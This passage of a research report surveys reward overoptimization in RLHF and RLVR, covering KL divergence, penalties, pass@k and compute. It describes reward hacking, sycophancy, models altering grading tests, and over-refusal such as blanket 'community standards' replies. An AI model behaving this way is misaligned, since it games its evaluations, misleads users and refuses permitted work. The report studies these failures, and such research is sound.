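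A stronger judge can detect a decline in quality that the training judge misses. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, grade the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had dropped to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score on the same answers rose from about 60% to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. By the end of that run, every answer reached the length limit, and many late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

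Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by ignoring a random part of the criteria at each training step. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average late score by 2 points on the medical questions and 7 on the science questions, but it raised the best score at any checkpoint by only 0.3 and 2.3 points. A team that could reliably stop at the peak would therefore gain much less from the method than one that trained for a fixed number of steps.

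Benchmarks on other skills are an easier way to detect reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that when a helpfulness reward model was hacked during training, performance on complex reasoning tasks fell. According to Lambert, the Allen Institute for AI passed over the checkpoints of its open model Olmo 3 that did best on AI-graded chat benchmarks and released one with better mathematics, coding and reasoning scores. Researchers are also looking for signs of reward hacking inside the network. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a policy learned to apologize because its reward model gave apologies high scores. The policy's internal activations differed clearly between exploitative and normal responses, though the comparison covered only 16 responses.

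The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 got past all of OpenAI's checks. In Lambert's account, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings overpowered the main rewards. The update did well on benchmarks, and users in trials preferred it. Some expert testers said it "felt off", but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released it anyway, then withdrew it three days later. Early stopping prevents only failures that somebody measures, and here even users' preferences were a poor guide to what was good for them.

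### What the curves show about catastrophe

The experiments confirm part of the theory behind the catastrophe arguments. Flawed proxies are useful under moderate optimization pressure, but past some point more pressure often does harm. That point can come long before a policy gets close to exact maximization. In OpenAI's summarization work, it came at around 10 nats.

We can learn much less from these results about how bad things get after the peak. In the language model experiments, the policy writes an answer, a model scores it, and the episode ends. The worst available outcome is a bad answer, such as the tornado or a page of empty headers. The policy cannot black out a power grid, and nothing it writes changes its later options. Because the available outcomes include no catastrophe, even a perfect maximizer could not cause one. The mild decline is therefore weak evidence about agents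 that act in the world. So is the small effect of policy size, because a more capable policy can still only write an answer.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward hacking by what the policy exploits, from surface features such as length and politeness to the tests, logs and tools around the model, which an agent may be able to alter. Experiments on single text answers leave out exploits of those tests, logs and tools, but stronger reinforcement learning has since produced examples of them.

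The fitted formulas aren't evidence of catastrophe either. In both, the gold score falls without limit as d grows, which Gao and colleagues note implies an unbounded loss of utility. But their best-of-n data end at about 10 nats, and we can't infer what happens at 1,000 from a formula that fits that range. The gold score also comes from a reward model, so a very low score means only that the model rates a piece of text as very poor.

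Averages also hide rare events. Aouad and colleagues tested their proxies on about a million responses. If optimization had raised the probability of a harmful response from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million, that response would almost certainly not have appeared among them, and a single appearance would not have noticeably changed the average. Finally, the gold model replaces human raters, so these experiments leave out any gap between what raters choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues think this gap may account for most of the difficulty of specifying a good objective.

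## How far training on human preferences moves models

In the gold-model experiments, true reward rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the original model grew, so it matters how far training on human preferences moves real models. Developers have published few measurements of this distance. OpenAI reported 250 nats per response for an over-optimized summarization model, and an early Anthropic assistant usually stayed below 100. Most reports give only the penalty strength β and the number of training steps, which do not determine the distance. The most detailed reports date from 2020 to 2023 and describe models that have since been superseded.

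### Two published distances

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They collected 64,832 human comparisons, fitted reward models to them and optimized policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. The reference policy was the same model after supervised fine-tuning on the posters' own summaries.

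They also trained policies with different penalty strengths against an earlier reward model to study the effects of too much optimization. With more optimization, people's ratings of the summaries first improved and then fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. One of these policies reached a KL divergence of 250 nats. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge included "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" and ended with "pls halp". It used almost the same wording for several posts on other subjects.

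Best-of-n would need about 10¹⁰⁹ samples to move 250 nats, which is about 5 nats per token over 48 tokens. The KL divergence cannot exceed the average of −ln p, where p is the supervised model's probability for the whole response, so a policy can move that far only by writing text to which the supervised model assigns very low probability. The supervised model must have given a typical token in these summaries a probability of at most about 1 in 180.

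*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the KL divergence was typically below 100 nats when Anthropic trained models of up to 52 billion parameters with PPO. Responses had at most 128 tokens in most runs, so 100 nats over a full-length response is about 0.8 nats per token, which fluent text can easily produce. A divergence that could mean garbled text in a short summary can therefore occur with ordinary prose in a longer answer.

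The training achieved much less than a distance of 100 nats suggests. Best-of-n sampling would need about 10⁴⁴ samples to move that far, but Bai and colleagues estimated "very roughly and heuristically" that their final models did about as well as, or better than, picking the best of 64 responses from the starting model. Best-of-64 is only 3.2 nats from the starting model (they give 4.2, which is ln 64 without the correction term). Stiennon and colleagues likewise found that PPO and best-of-n summaries with the same reward were of similar quality, although the PPO policy had moved farther. Much of the movement in these runs probably did little to raise the reward.

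### Penalties and step counts

Other reports give a run's settings but not how far the model moved. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, gives a β of 0.02 and 256,000 sampled responses, in 500 batches of 512. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used a β of 0.01 for its smaller chat models and 0.005 for its larger ones, with 200 to 400 batches of 512. Before running PPO, Meta had improved the model by rejection sampling. It drew several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on it.

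*Baichuan 2* (2023), on a pair of Chinese open models, reports a β that fell from 0.2 to 0.005. *HelpSteer* (2023) gives settings for both PPO and DPO, the method that trains directly on preference pairs. Two later research runs still used similar values. *RLBFF* (2025) tested 0.01 and 0.05 and used 0.01, and *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) used 0.001. Dashes in the table mark missing figures.

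| Run | Method | Steps | β | Reference policy | KL divergence (nats per response) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, main runs | PPO | about 1,950 batches of 512 or 3,900 of 256 | 0.05 | supervised summarizer | – |
| Stiennon and colleagues, over-optimized policy | PPO | – | – | supervised summarizer | 250 |
| Bai and colleagues | PPO | – | 0.001 | model before any supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations | usually below 100 |
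| InstructGPT | PPO | 500 batches of 512 | 0.02 | supervised fine-tuned model | – |
| *Llama 2* | PPO after rejection sampling | 200–400 batches of 512 | 0.01 or 0.005 | "original policy" | – |
| *Baichuan 2* | PPO | 350 iterations | 0.2, falling to 0.005 | fixed reference model | – |
| *HelpSteer* | PPO | batches of 512 | 0.005 | – | – |
| *HelpSteer* | DPO | one pass over the data | 0.2 | supervised fine-tuned model | – |
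| *RLBFF* | reinforcement learning | three passes, 128 prompts per batch | 0.01 | – | – |
| *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* | PPO | about 420 batches of 256 | 0.001 | – | – |

The training details for InstructGPT and Llama 2 don't include the final KL divergence, which would show how far each model moved. The table also has no row for a current model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Lambert describes cutting-edge research in this area as "often hidden within large technology companies". He also writes that researchers follow the KL divergence closely during training, partly because a very large value can reveal a bug, so developers probably have these numbers even when they don't publish them.

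### Why β does not give the distance

The missing distances can't be reliably calculated from β. If the reference policy's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best policy under the penalty is σ²/(2β²) nats from the reference policy. With σ = 1, this is 200 nats for the β in the summarization runs, 1,250 for InstructGPT, 20,000 for the larger Llama 2 models and 500,000 for Bai and colleagues, whose runs usually stayed below 100 nats.

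Real scores can't follow a bell curve that far into the tail, so these distances are not realistic predictions. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the penalty did not stop the Anthropic runs. At 100 nats, a β of 0.001 subtracts only 0.1 points from the reward, and a 0.1-point lead corresponds to a 52.5% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty had very little effect and might be unnecessary.

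In runs like these, the number of steps, the size of each update and the choice of checkpoint limit the optimization much more than the training objective does. Meta used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop training Llama 2. This kind of limit depends on developers continuing to stop early, because the model would score higher on the objective if training moved it much further.

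The DPO settings in *HelpSteer* suggest the same thing. The β for DPO was 40 times as large as the β for PPO, although the two methods have the same optimal policy for a given reward and β. One explanation is that a PPO run stops long before it reaches that policy, so a very small β does less harm than it would if training ran to completion.

Developers also adjust β to get the distance they want. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI researchers say they chose β in an "ad-hoc way" to reach a range of KL divergence that seemed reasonable, and usually used 0.02. However, a given β does not reliably produce a given distance. Rafailov and colleagues found that with the same settings, their 1-billion-parameter model moved much farther than their larger ones, and that IPO generally moved models less than DPO. When *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty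 on a summarization task, reward did not rise steadily with the final KL divergence, a sign of considerable noise in training.

Weakening the penalty that limits how far a policy moves can reduce the reward it earns. In the reinforcement learning runs of *SuperHF* (2023), the average score was −1.85 with a penalty coefficient (β) of 0.2 and −2.86 with no penalty. The paper attributes the lower score to unstable training.

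### What the reference policy leaves out

Most of these runs measure distance from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. For a response y, the change in log-probability from the base model to the final policy is the sum of two parts:

ln( π(y) / base(y) ) = ln( π(y) / SFT(y) ) + ln( SFT(y) / base(y) )

Here SFT is the supervised fine-tuned model. Averaged over the final policy's responses, the left side is the KL divergence from the base model, and the first term on the right is the KL divergence usually reported for RLHF, which omits the second term. Suppose the base model answers a question directly only one time in 1,000, and fine-tuning makes it always do so without changing the relative probabilities of the direct answers. The second term is then ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, before RLHF begins.

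Anthropic's figure leaves out less of the training. Bai and colleagues started from a model trained with context distillation rather than one fine-tuned on demonstrations. Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. The prompt contained example conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, and Bai and colleagues liken the effect to simple prompting. Their 100 nats therefore include some changes that OpenAI's pipeline made during supervised fine-tuning, so the two companies' figures are not directly comparable. For Llama 2, a distance measured from the start of PPO would also leave out the earlier rejection sampling, which Meta repeated over several rounds.

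### What the movement bought

Bai and colleagues found that for much of training, reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. At that rate, going from 25 to 100 nats doubles the gain in reward. They explain this relationship by considering a small change in the policy. The KL divergence has its minimum, zero, at the starting policy, so it grows with the square of the change. The starting policy was not optimized for reward, so reward grows in direct proportion to the change. The gain in reward is therefore proportional to √KL.

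This suggests that the approximation for small changes held through most of their training. They conjecture that in this range, reinforcement learning mainly makes the model favor some of its existing behaviors, whereas new skills might show up as a departure from the line. If so, RLHF of this kind is much closer to selecting among ordinary responses than to the open-ended search in the catastrophe arguments. The evidence is indirect, because many processes could produce a similar line. The line also describes only the proxy reward. In the experiment that split the preference data between two reward models, their scores began to diverge after about 150,000 training samples.

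People chose summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model, which was trained on human preferences, over the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, although supervised fine-tuning contributed to that result. InstructGPT also followed explicit instructions about format and length more often than GPT-3, and made up facts less often when the prompt contained the information it needed. According to Lambert, preference training mainly changes style and improves capabilities less.

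### Side effects

Differences in length explain about a third of the improvement from human feedback in the 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer. The reward model was biased toward longer text. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model gave the edited version the higher score less than two thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about three quarters of the time.

A tight limit on KL divergence doesn't necessarily prevent overoptimization. Rafailov and colleagues found that response length alone better predicted the reward implied by a DPO-trained model when the model was smaller or the KL limit was tighter. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity or a tight KL limit relies on the simplest features of the preference data. Correcting for length changed the tradeoff between KL divergence and win rate but did not remove overoptimization.

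At an earlier stage of Anthropic's project, training against harmful answers produced too many refusals. Many policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, for instance recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. Refusing is easier to learn than answering helpfully, and it scores well on harmful requests. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. A single KL figure for the whole run does not show this difference between types of prompts.

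In a more extreme example from *SuperHF*, a model trained with the paper's method but no KL penalty answered a question about how an ice cream machine works by saying that the content violated "community standards". The model gave this reply or a close variant to nearly every attempt to provoke harmful output, and to some harmless questions. Llama 2's chat model became known for a similar problem. Lambert gives the example of a user who asked how to kill (stop) a Linux process and got a lecture about harming living beings. He blames the developers' choices about training data more than RLHF itself.

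RLHF also made responses less varied. On a test of gender bias, Anthropic's RLHF models behaved much like the starting models did when sampled at a temperature of about 0.6, which makes likely words even more likely. This is a mild form of the distribution collapse that a KL penalty is meant to prevent.

Some models lost skills during preference training. The third RLHF version of Llama 2 was worse at writing rhyming poems than earlier versions, so Meta added the best responses from all previous rounds to the training data. The largest GPT-3 model scored 64.3 on SQuADv2, a reading comprehension test, without example questions. It scored 57.7 after supervised fine-tuning and 43.7 after reinforcement learning with PPO, but 59.9 when OpenAI mixed pretraining text into that stage. But Anthropic's models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on most standard tests after RLHF, while its small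 models got worse.

OpenAI also tried to prevent the losses with a stronger KL penalty. Even a β of 2, 100 times the usual value, did not fully restore a 1.3-billion-parameter model's scores, although the penalty was for diverging from the pretrained model itself. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts. The model's behavior on other prompts can change without increasing the measured KL divergence, so a small published divergence would not show that the model had changed little on those prompts too.

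## How far reinforcement learning on checkable tasks moves models

Many RLVR recipes since 2025 have no KL penalty, so their training objective does not penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. In experiments on open models, RLVR still usually changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. Researchers dispute whether it teaches a model anything new or only makes existing abilities more reliable. Most of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

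### One update

A recipe that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published as *DAPO* (2025) is a useful example, because its details are public and many later studies build on it. It modifies group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an earlier method from DeepSeek. In each round, the model writes 16 answers to each of 512 mathematics problems. A program gives an answer a reward of 1 if its final result is right and −1 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each answer with the others in its group:

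advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so right answers are reinforced more strongly when they are rare. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in right answers more likely and the tokens in wrong answers less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a mistaken step in an answer that ends up right also becomes more likely.

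The algorithm makes this adjustment in 16 smaller updates and limits it by clipping, which means it stops pushing a token's probability up once it reaches 1.28 times its value when the model wrote the answers, and stops pushing it down at 0.8 times that value. The usual upper limit is 1.2, which lets a token with a probability of 1% rise only to about 1.2% in a round. With that limit, the model soon wrote nearly identical answers to some problems, and raising it kept the answers more varied. With this and several other changes, Alibaba's open base model Qwen2.5-32B reached 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 30% when trained with plain GRPO.

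### Training without a KL penalty

The ByteDance and Tsinghua researchers dropped the KL penalty, which restricts how far a model moves from its starting point. They considered the restriction unnecessary because a model that learns to write long chains of thought can move far from that point. This is an argument for letting the model move, and it gives no assurance that the model stays close. They also used a checking program instead of a reward model to avoid reward hacking.

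The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two recipes that keep the KL penalty, REINFORCE++ and a method from the Kimi team. Experiments on whether the penalty helps give mixed results. In *ARMOR* (2026), which used DAPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, penalizing distance from the base model quickly made performance worse. Penalizing distance from the best checkpoint so far did not make training both stable and effective either. One explanation is that the penalty is small when a model collapses onto a few shortcuts that the reference policy already used. For example, a policy that always does something the reference policy did 5% of the time has a KL divergence from it of only about 3 nats.

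*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) found the opposite when training a 14-billion-parameter model to complete long tasks as an agent. The main run used a very weak penalty (β = 0.0001). Without the penalty, the model's choices became almost deterministic, and the gradient, which determines the parameter updates, grew to about 10,000 times its size in any run with the penalty. The training reward was 0.98 at that point, so it did not reveal the problem. Each setting had only one run.

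### What still holds the model back

Without a penalty, the main restraint is that the model learns only from its own answers. If it solves a problem one time in 1,000, a group of 16 answers contains a correct one 1.6% of the time. Otherwise, all 16 answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the problem has no effect on the update. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this restraint, because it can train the model on text it would almost never write.

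Bounded rewards also slow the model's movement. Once the model solves a problem every time, all the advantages in that problem's group of answers are zero, so the problem stops changing the model. DAPO partly counteracts this by discarding problems whose answers are all right or all wrong, and sampling until the batch contains only problems with mixed results. The training signal therefore doesn't fade as the model masters more of the training set.

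Clipping limits how fast a token's probability changes more than how far it can move. The limit in each round is relative to the policy that wrote that round's answers, so changes compound across rounds. A token whose probability grew by a factor of 1.28 per round could go from one in a million to near certainty in about 56 rounds. The model would first have to write the token, and the token would have to keep appearing in successful answers.

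### RL's Razor

In theory, a model that learns from its own answers can stay as close to its starting point as the task allows. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proved in *RL's Razor* that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the always-passing policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. Training with a KL penalty leads to the same policy as the penalty's weight approaches zero. For the coding model that initially solves a task honestly 20% of the time and passes by a shortcut 0.1% of the time, this policy is only 1.6 nats from the starting policy.

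Their proof models training as repeatedly filtering the model's answers and refitting the model to those that pass, which preserves the ratio between the probabilities of the honest solution and the shortcut. Actual updates need not preserve it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, describe how a common answer appears in more samples, gets reinforced more often and becomes more common still. In the simplest form of the update, which treats each answer as a single choice, the honest solution's log-probability is pushed up 200 times as strongly as the shortcut's. That helps in this example, but if the shortcut were the more common answer, training would favor it in the same way.

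To test how far training moves real models, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They compared GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with no KL penalty, against supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. They trained dozens of models with different settings and used unrelated tests of knowledge, coding and instruction following to measure how much each had forgotten. At equal skill on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had moved less from the original model and forgotten less. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss of other skills.

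To study the cause, they built a toy task in which a small network labels handwritten digits. Any even label counts as correct for an even digit, so many different policies are equally good. They measured forgetting by how well the network still recognized pictures of clothing. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. For the language models, it explained 71%. Supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when they chose the labels to keep the KL divergence as small as possible. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore came from the answers it trained on. In a comparison on the science questions, that advantage didn't depend on whether the algorithm also penalized wrong answers.

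The KL divergence in these results is KL(π₀ ‖ π), which averages over the original model's responses, while the KL penalty and the theorem use KL(π ‖ π₀). KL(π₀ ‖ π) suits a study of forgetting because it is large when the trained model has stopped doing things the original did. In the toy task, KL(π ‖ π₀) predicted forgetting almost as well (R² = 0.93). But the two can differ enormously, and KL(π₀ ‖ π) is infinite if the trained model never gives an answer that the original sometimes gave. So we can't compare these distances directly with those published for RLHF.

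In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on a task shifted safety-related traits such as sycophancy in all four models tested, while RLVR left those traits close to where they started. The RLVR runs used a KL penalty, so they don't show how much the traits would shift without one.

### Few tokens change

RLVR can greatly improve a model's scores by changing its next-token probabilities at only a small share of positions. In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR. They compared the base and trained models' next-token probabilities at each position in answers the trained models had written. The difference was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model, and at more than 98% for SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained GRPO model. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model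 changed many more positions.

They then let the base model write answers but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two differed noticeably. For SimpleRL, changing about 38 tokens per answer, or 4% of the tokens, raised the base model's score on the 2024 AIME from 8% to above 25%, roughly the trained model's level. For DAPO, changing about 280 tokens, or 8%, raised the score to 44%. Conversely, when the DAPO model wrote the answers, replacing about 170 tokens with the base model's choices brought its score back down to about 8%.

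At the positions that changed noticeably, the trained model's most likely token was already among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's new top tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model. The Qwen team thinks these rare changes may still matter, because they were more common in the stronger model.

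A small share of changed tokens can still add up to a large KL divergence. If training raised the probability of each of the 280 tokens from 20% to nearly 100%, the KL divergence would be about 450 nats per answer. That is more than the 250 nats at which OpenAI's summarizer produced garbled text, though the 450 nats would be spread over an answer of several thousand tokens. Each change could look sensible on its own, and together they could still produce an answer that the base model would almost never have written.

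### Few weights seem to change

Studies of model weights support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared released models with the models they started from. RLVR had left between 47% and 86% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning between 2% and 60%. But Shenfeld and colleagues traced this pattern to bfloat16, a number format that rounds very small updates to zero. When they trained in a more precise format, performance was the same but the weights no longer stayed unchanged. The *Sparsity Curse* result therefore shows that the updates are small, but not that RLVR leaves most of the network unchanged.

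*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaced each trained model with a linear approximation, which assumes that outputs change in proportion to changes in the weights. The approximation was close to the real model for four RLVR models (KL divergence between 0.04 and 0.13), but not for two models trained by supervised fine-tuning (12.7 and 17.9). This suggests that RLVR mostly adjusts how a model uses features it already has. The models were released ones that had received different amounts of training, so this is not a controlled comparison of the two methods.

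Studies of network internals disagree about whether RLVR creates anything new inside a model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end.

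### New abilities or more reliable old ones

The main evidence in this dispute is a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. For a problem that it solves with probability p on each try,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The RLVR models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RLVR version at k = 128. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share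 solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes existing abilities more reliable but adds no new ones. To check whether base models were just guessing, they examined 25 hard arithmetic problems that one base model had solved and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the RLVR model's answers, though this test covered only two problems. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's reasoning expanded the set of problems the small model could solve.

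ProRL, a 2025 study, challenged this conclusion by training models for longer. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL found that the range of problems the models could solve kept expanding on some difficult coding tasks and some unfamiliar kinds of task, but leveled off on others.

Part of the disagreement comes from how pass@256 behaves. If training raises a problem's success rate from 30% to 90%, pass@256 barely changes, because it was already almost 100%. If the rate on another problem falls from 1% to 0.1%, pass@256 falls from 92% to 23%. The measure therefore misses most of what RLVR improves and is very sensitive to the loss of rare successes. Chen and colleagues show that such losses can mask gains on new problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 epochs on a mathematics dataset. The trained model solved some problems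 that the base model had failed in all 256 tries, but it no longer solved a larger number that the base model had sometimes solved. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems with no right answers among eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks they tested.

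Nguyen and colleagues found something similar in November 2026 when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 512 steps on easy problems, hard problems or all the problems. The table shows pass@128 on three benchmarks.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
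| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

The gains from hard problems are about a point or less. When training on hard problems was extended to 2,048 steps, the model solved more and more of the problems that the starting model couldn't, but it forgot easier ones, so overall pass@128 fell. Nguyen and colleagues think this forgetting explains the conflicting results, because a model has much more to forget on familiar mathematics than on unfamiliar tasks, where the gains therefore show.

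Other evidence from 2026 is limited. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that RLVR does not expand abilities and calls its result "decisive", but the result rests on one small test, in which a 14-billion-parameter model trained for 200 steps gained 2.1 points on pass@1 and fell behind the base model on pass@64. By contrast, a 4-billion-parameter model in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) solved three problems from the 2025 AIME that neither its base model nor a GRPO version solved. The base model assigned low probability to these solutions, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained agent did better in two tries than its base model did in 16. But Yue and colleagues found that base models often needed tens or hundreds of tries to catch up, so 16 is too few to show whether training expanded the agent's abilities.

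RLVR can also teach a model to combine skills it learned separately. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model learned individual functions such as f and g but never saw the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the model to combine the functions, and it transferred this skill to new settings. The result could count as a new ability or as better use of old ones.

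Defining new abilities more strictly doesn't settle the dispute. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the base model could not solve the problem with any number of tries. Language models give almost any text some chance of appearing, so under unrestricted sampling almost no ability would count as new. For both learning and Goodhart effects, it is more useful to ask how rare a behavior can be before training and still become common through it.

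### From small experiments to frontier runs

RLVR depends on sampling, so finding much rarer behaviors takes much larger runs. A thousand rounds of DAPO produce about 8 million answers, so a behavior that occurs once in a million answers would appear about eight times without any reinforcement. A run with 100 times as many samples could find behaviors 100 times as rare, a difference of only 4.6 nats in log probability. Behaviors far rarer than that would still never appear directly.

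Training can still reach such behavior gradually. If an intermediate behavior earns some reward and becomes common, the next step may no longer be rare. The experiment with f and g shows that reinforcement learning can build on earlier progress in this way. Frontier runs are far larger than any of these experiments, so this process has more time.

The experiments also suggest that models move further from their starting points as training continues. In *Sparse but Critical*, the differences from the base model grew throughout training, fastest at the positions that changed most. Wu and colleagues found that the share of unchanged weights fell over time, and Nguyen and colleagues' linear approximation began to lose accuracy in their longer runs. Developers are also working to remove the limits that ended earlier runs. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration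 in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, found that GRPO gradually eliminates uncommon but useful words such as "wait" and "perhaps", after which progress stops. Protecting these words allowed them to train a 32-billion-parameter model stably for 3,000 steps.

Reinforcement learning's tendency to find solutions close to the starting model probably carries over to frontier models, because it comes from training on the model's own answers and doesn't depend on size. But measurements such as 83% of positions unchanged probably don't apply to them, because they come from short runs, mostly on mathematics that the base models already knew well. These measurements also cover only the reinforcement learning stage, while frontier pipelines often include supervised fine-tuning on other models' output, which can move a model much further.

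Staying close to the starting model is also less reassuring when that model is more capable. A small model may almost never alter the tests that grade its code. If a stronger model does so in one attempt out of 100, training can make it do so every time with a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats from the starting model. RLVR will quickly reinforce the behavior if the altered tests pass.

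## How much reinforcement learning compute has grown, and what it buys

The published experiments on RLVR used small models and short runs. Frontier developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, and at least one reportedly used more for it than for pretraining. Developers rarely publish how they divide compute between training stages, so most available figures are outside estimates.

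### From one percent to more than pretraining

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1. He reads OpenAI's charts as showing that the next model, o3, used about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, which would put o3 at about 10%. In July 2025 xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart that, as Ord reads it, shows roughly equal compute for reinforcement learning and pre-training.

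Cursor, which makes a code editor, seems to have gone further with its coding model Composer 1.5. It scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold from Composer 1, using the same pretrained model, according to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of Cursor's announcement. The marketing agency Digital Applied adds that post-training (everything after pretraining) used more compute than pretraining the base model. If nearly all of that post-training compute went to reinforcement learning, then Composer 1's reinforcement learning must already have used at least about 5% as much compute as its pretraining.

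| Model | Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | about 1% | Ord's estimate |
| o3 | about 10% | Ord's estimate for o1 and his reading of OpenAI's charts |
| Grok 4 | about 100% | Ord's reading of xAI's chart |
| Composer 1.5 | more than 100%, for all post-training | Digital Applied's account |

None of these rows gives an exact figure from a developer, and outsiders have also misjudged total compute. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had estimated (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

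Raising reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases total training compute by only 9%. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total training compute, unless developers use less compute for pretraining. Its share could even fall. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, which has to cover pretraining too.

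### The returns to more training

Ord argues that reinforcement learning yields poor returns on compute. He bases this on two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing scores on the AIME mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much compute to answer each problem raised the model's score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is about half as large, so Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% through training would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

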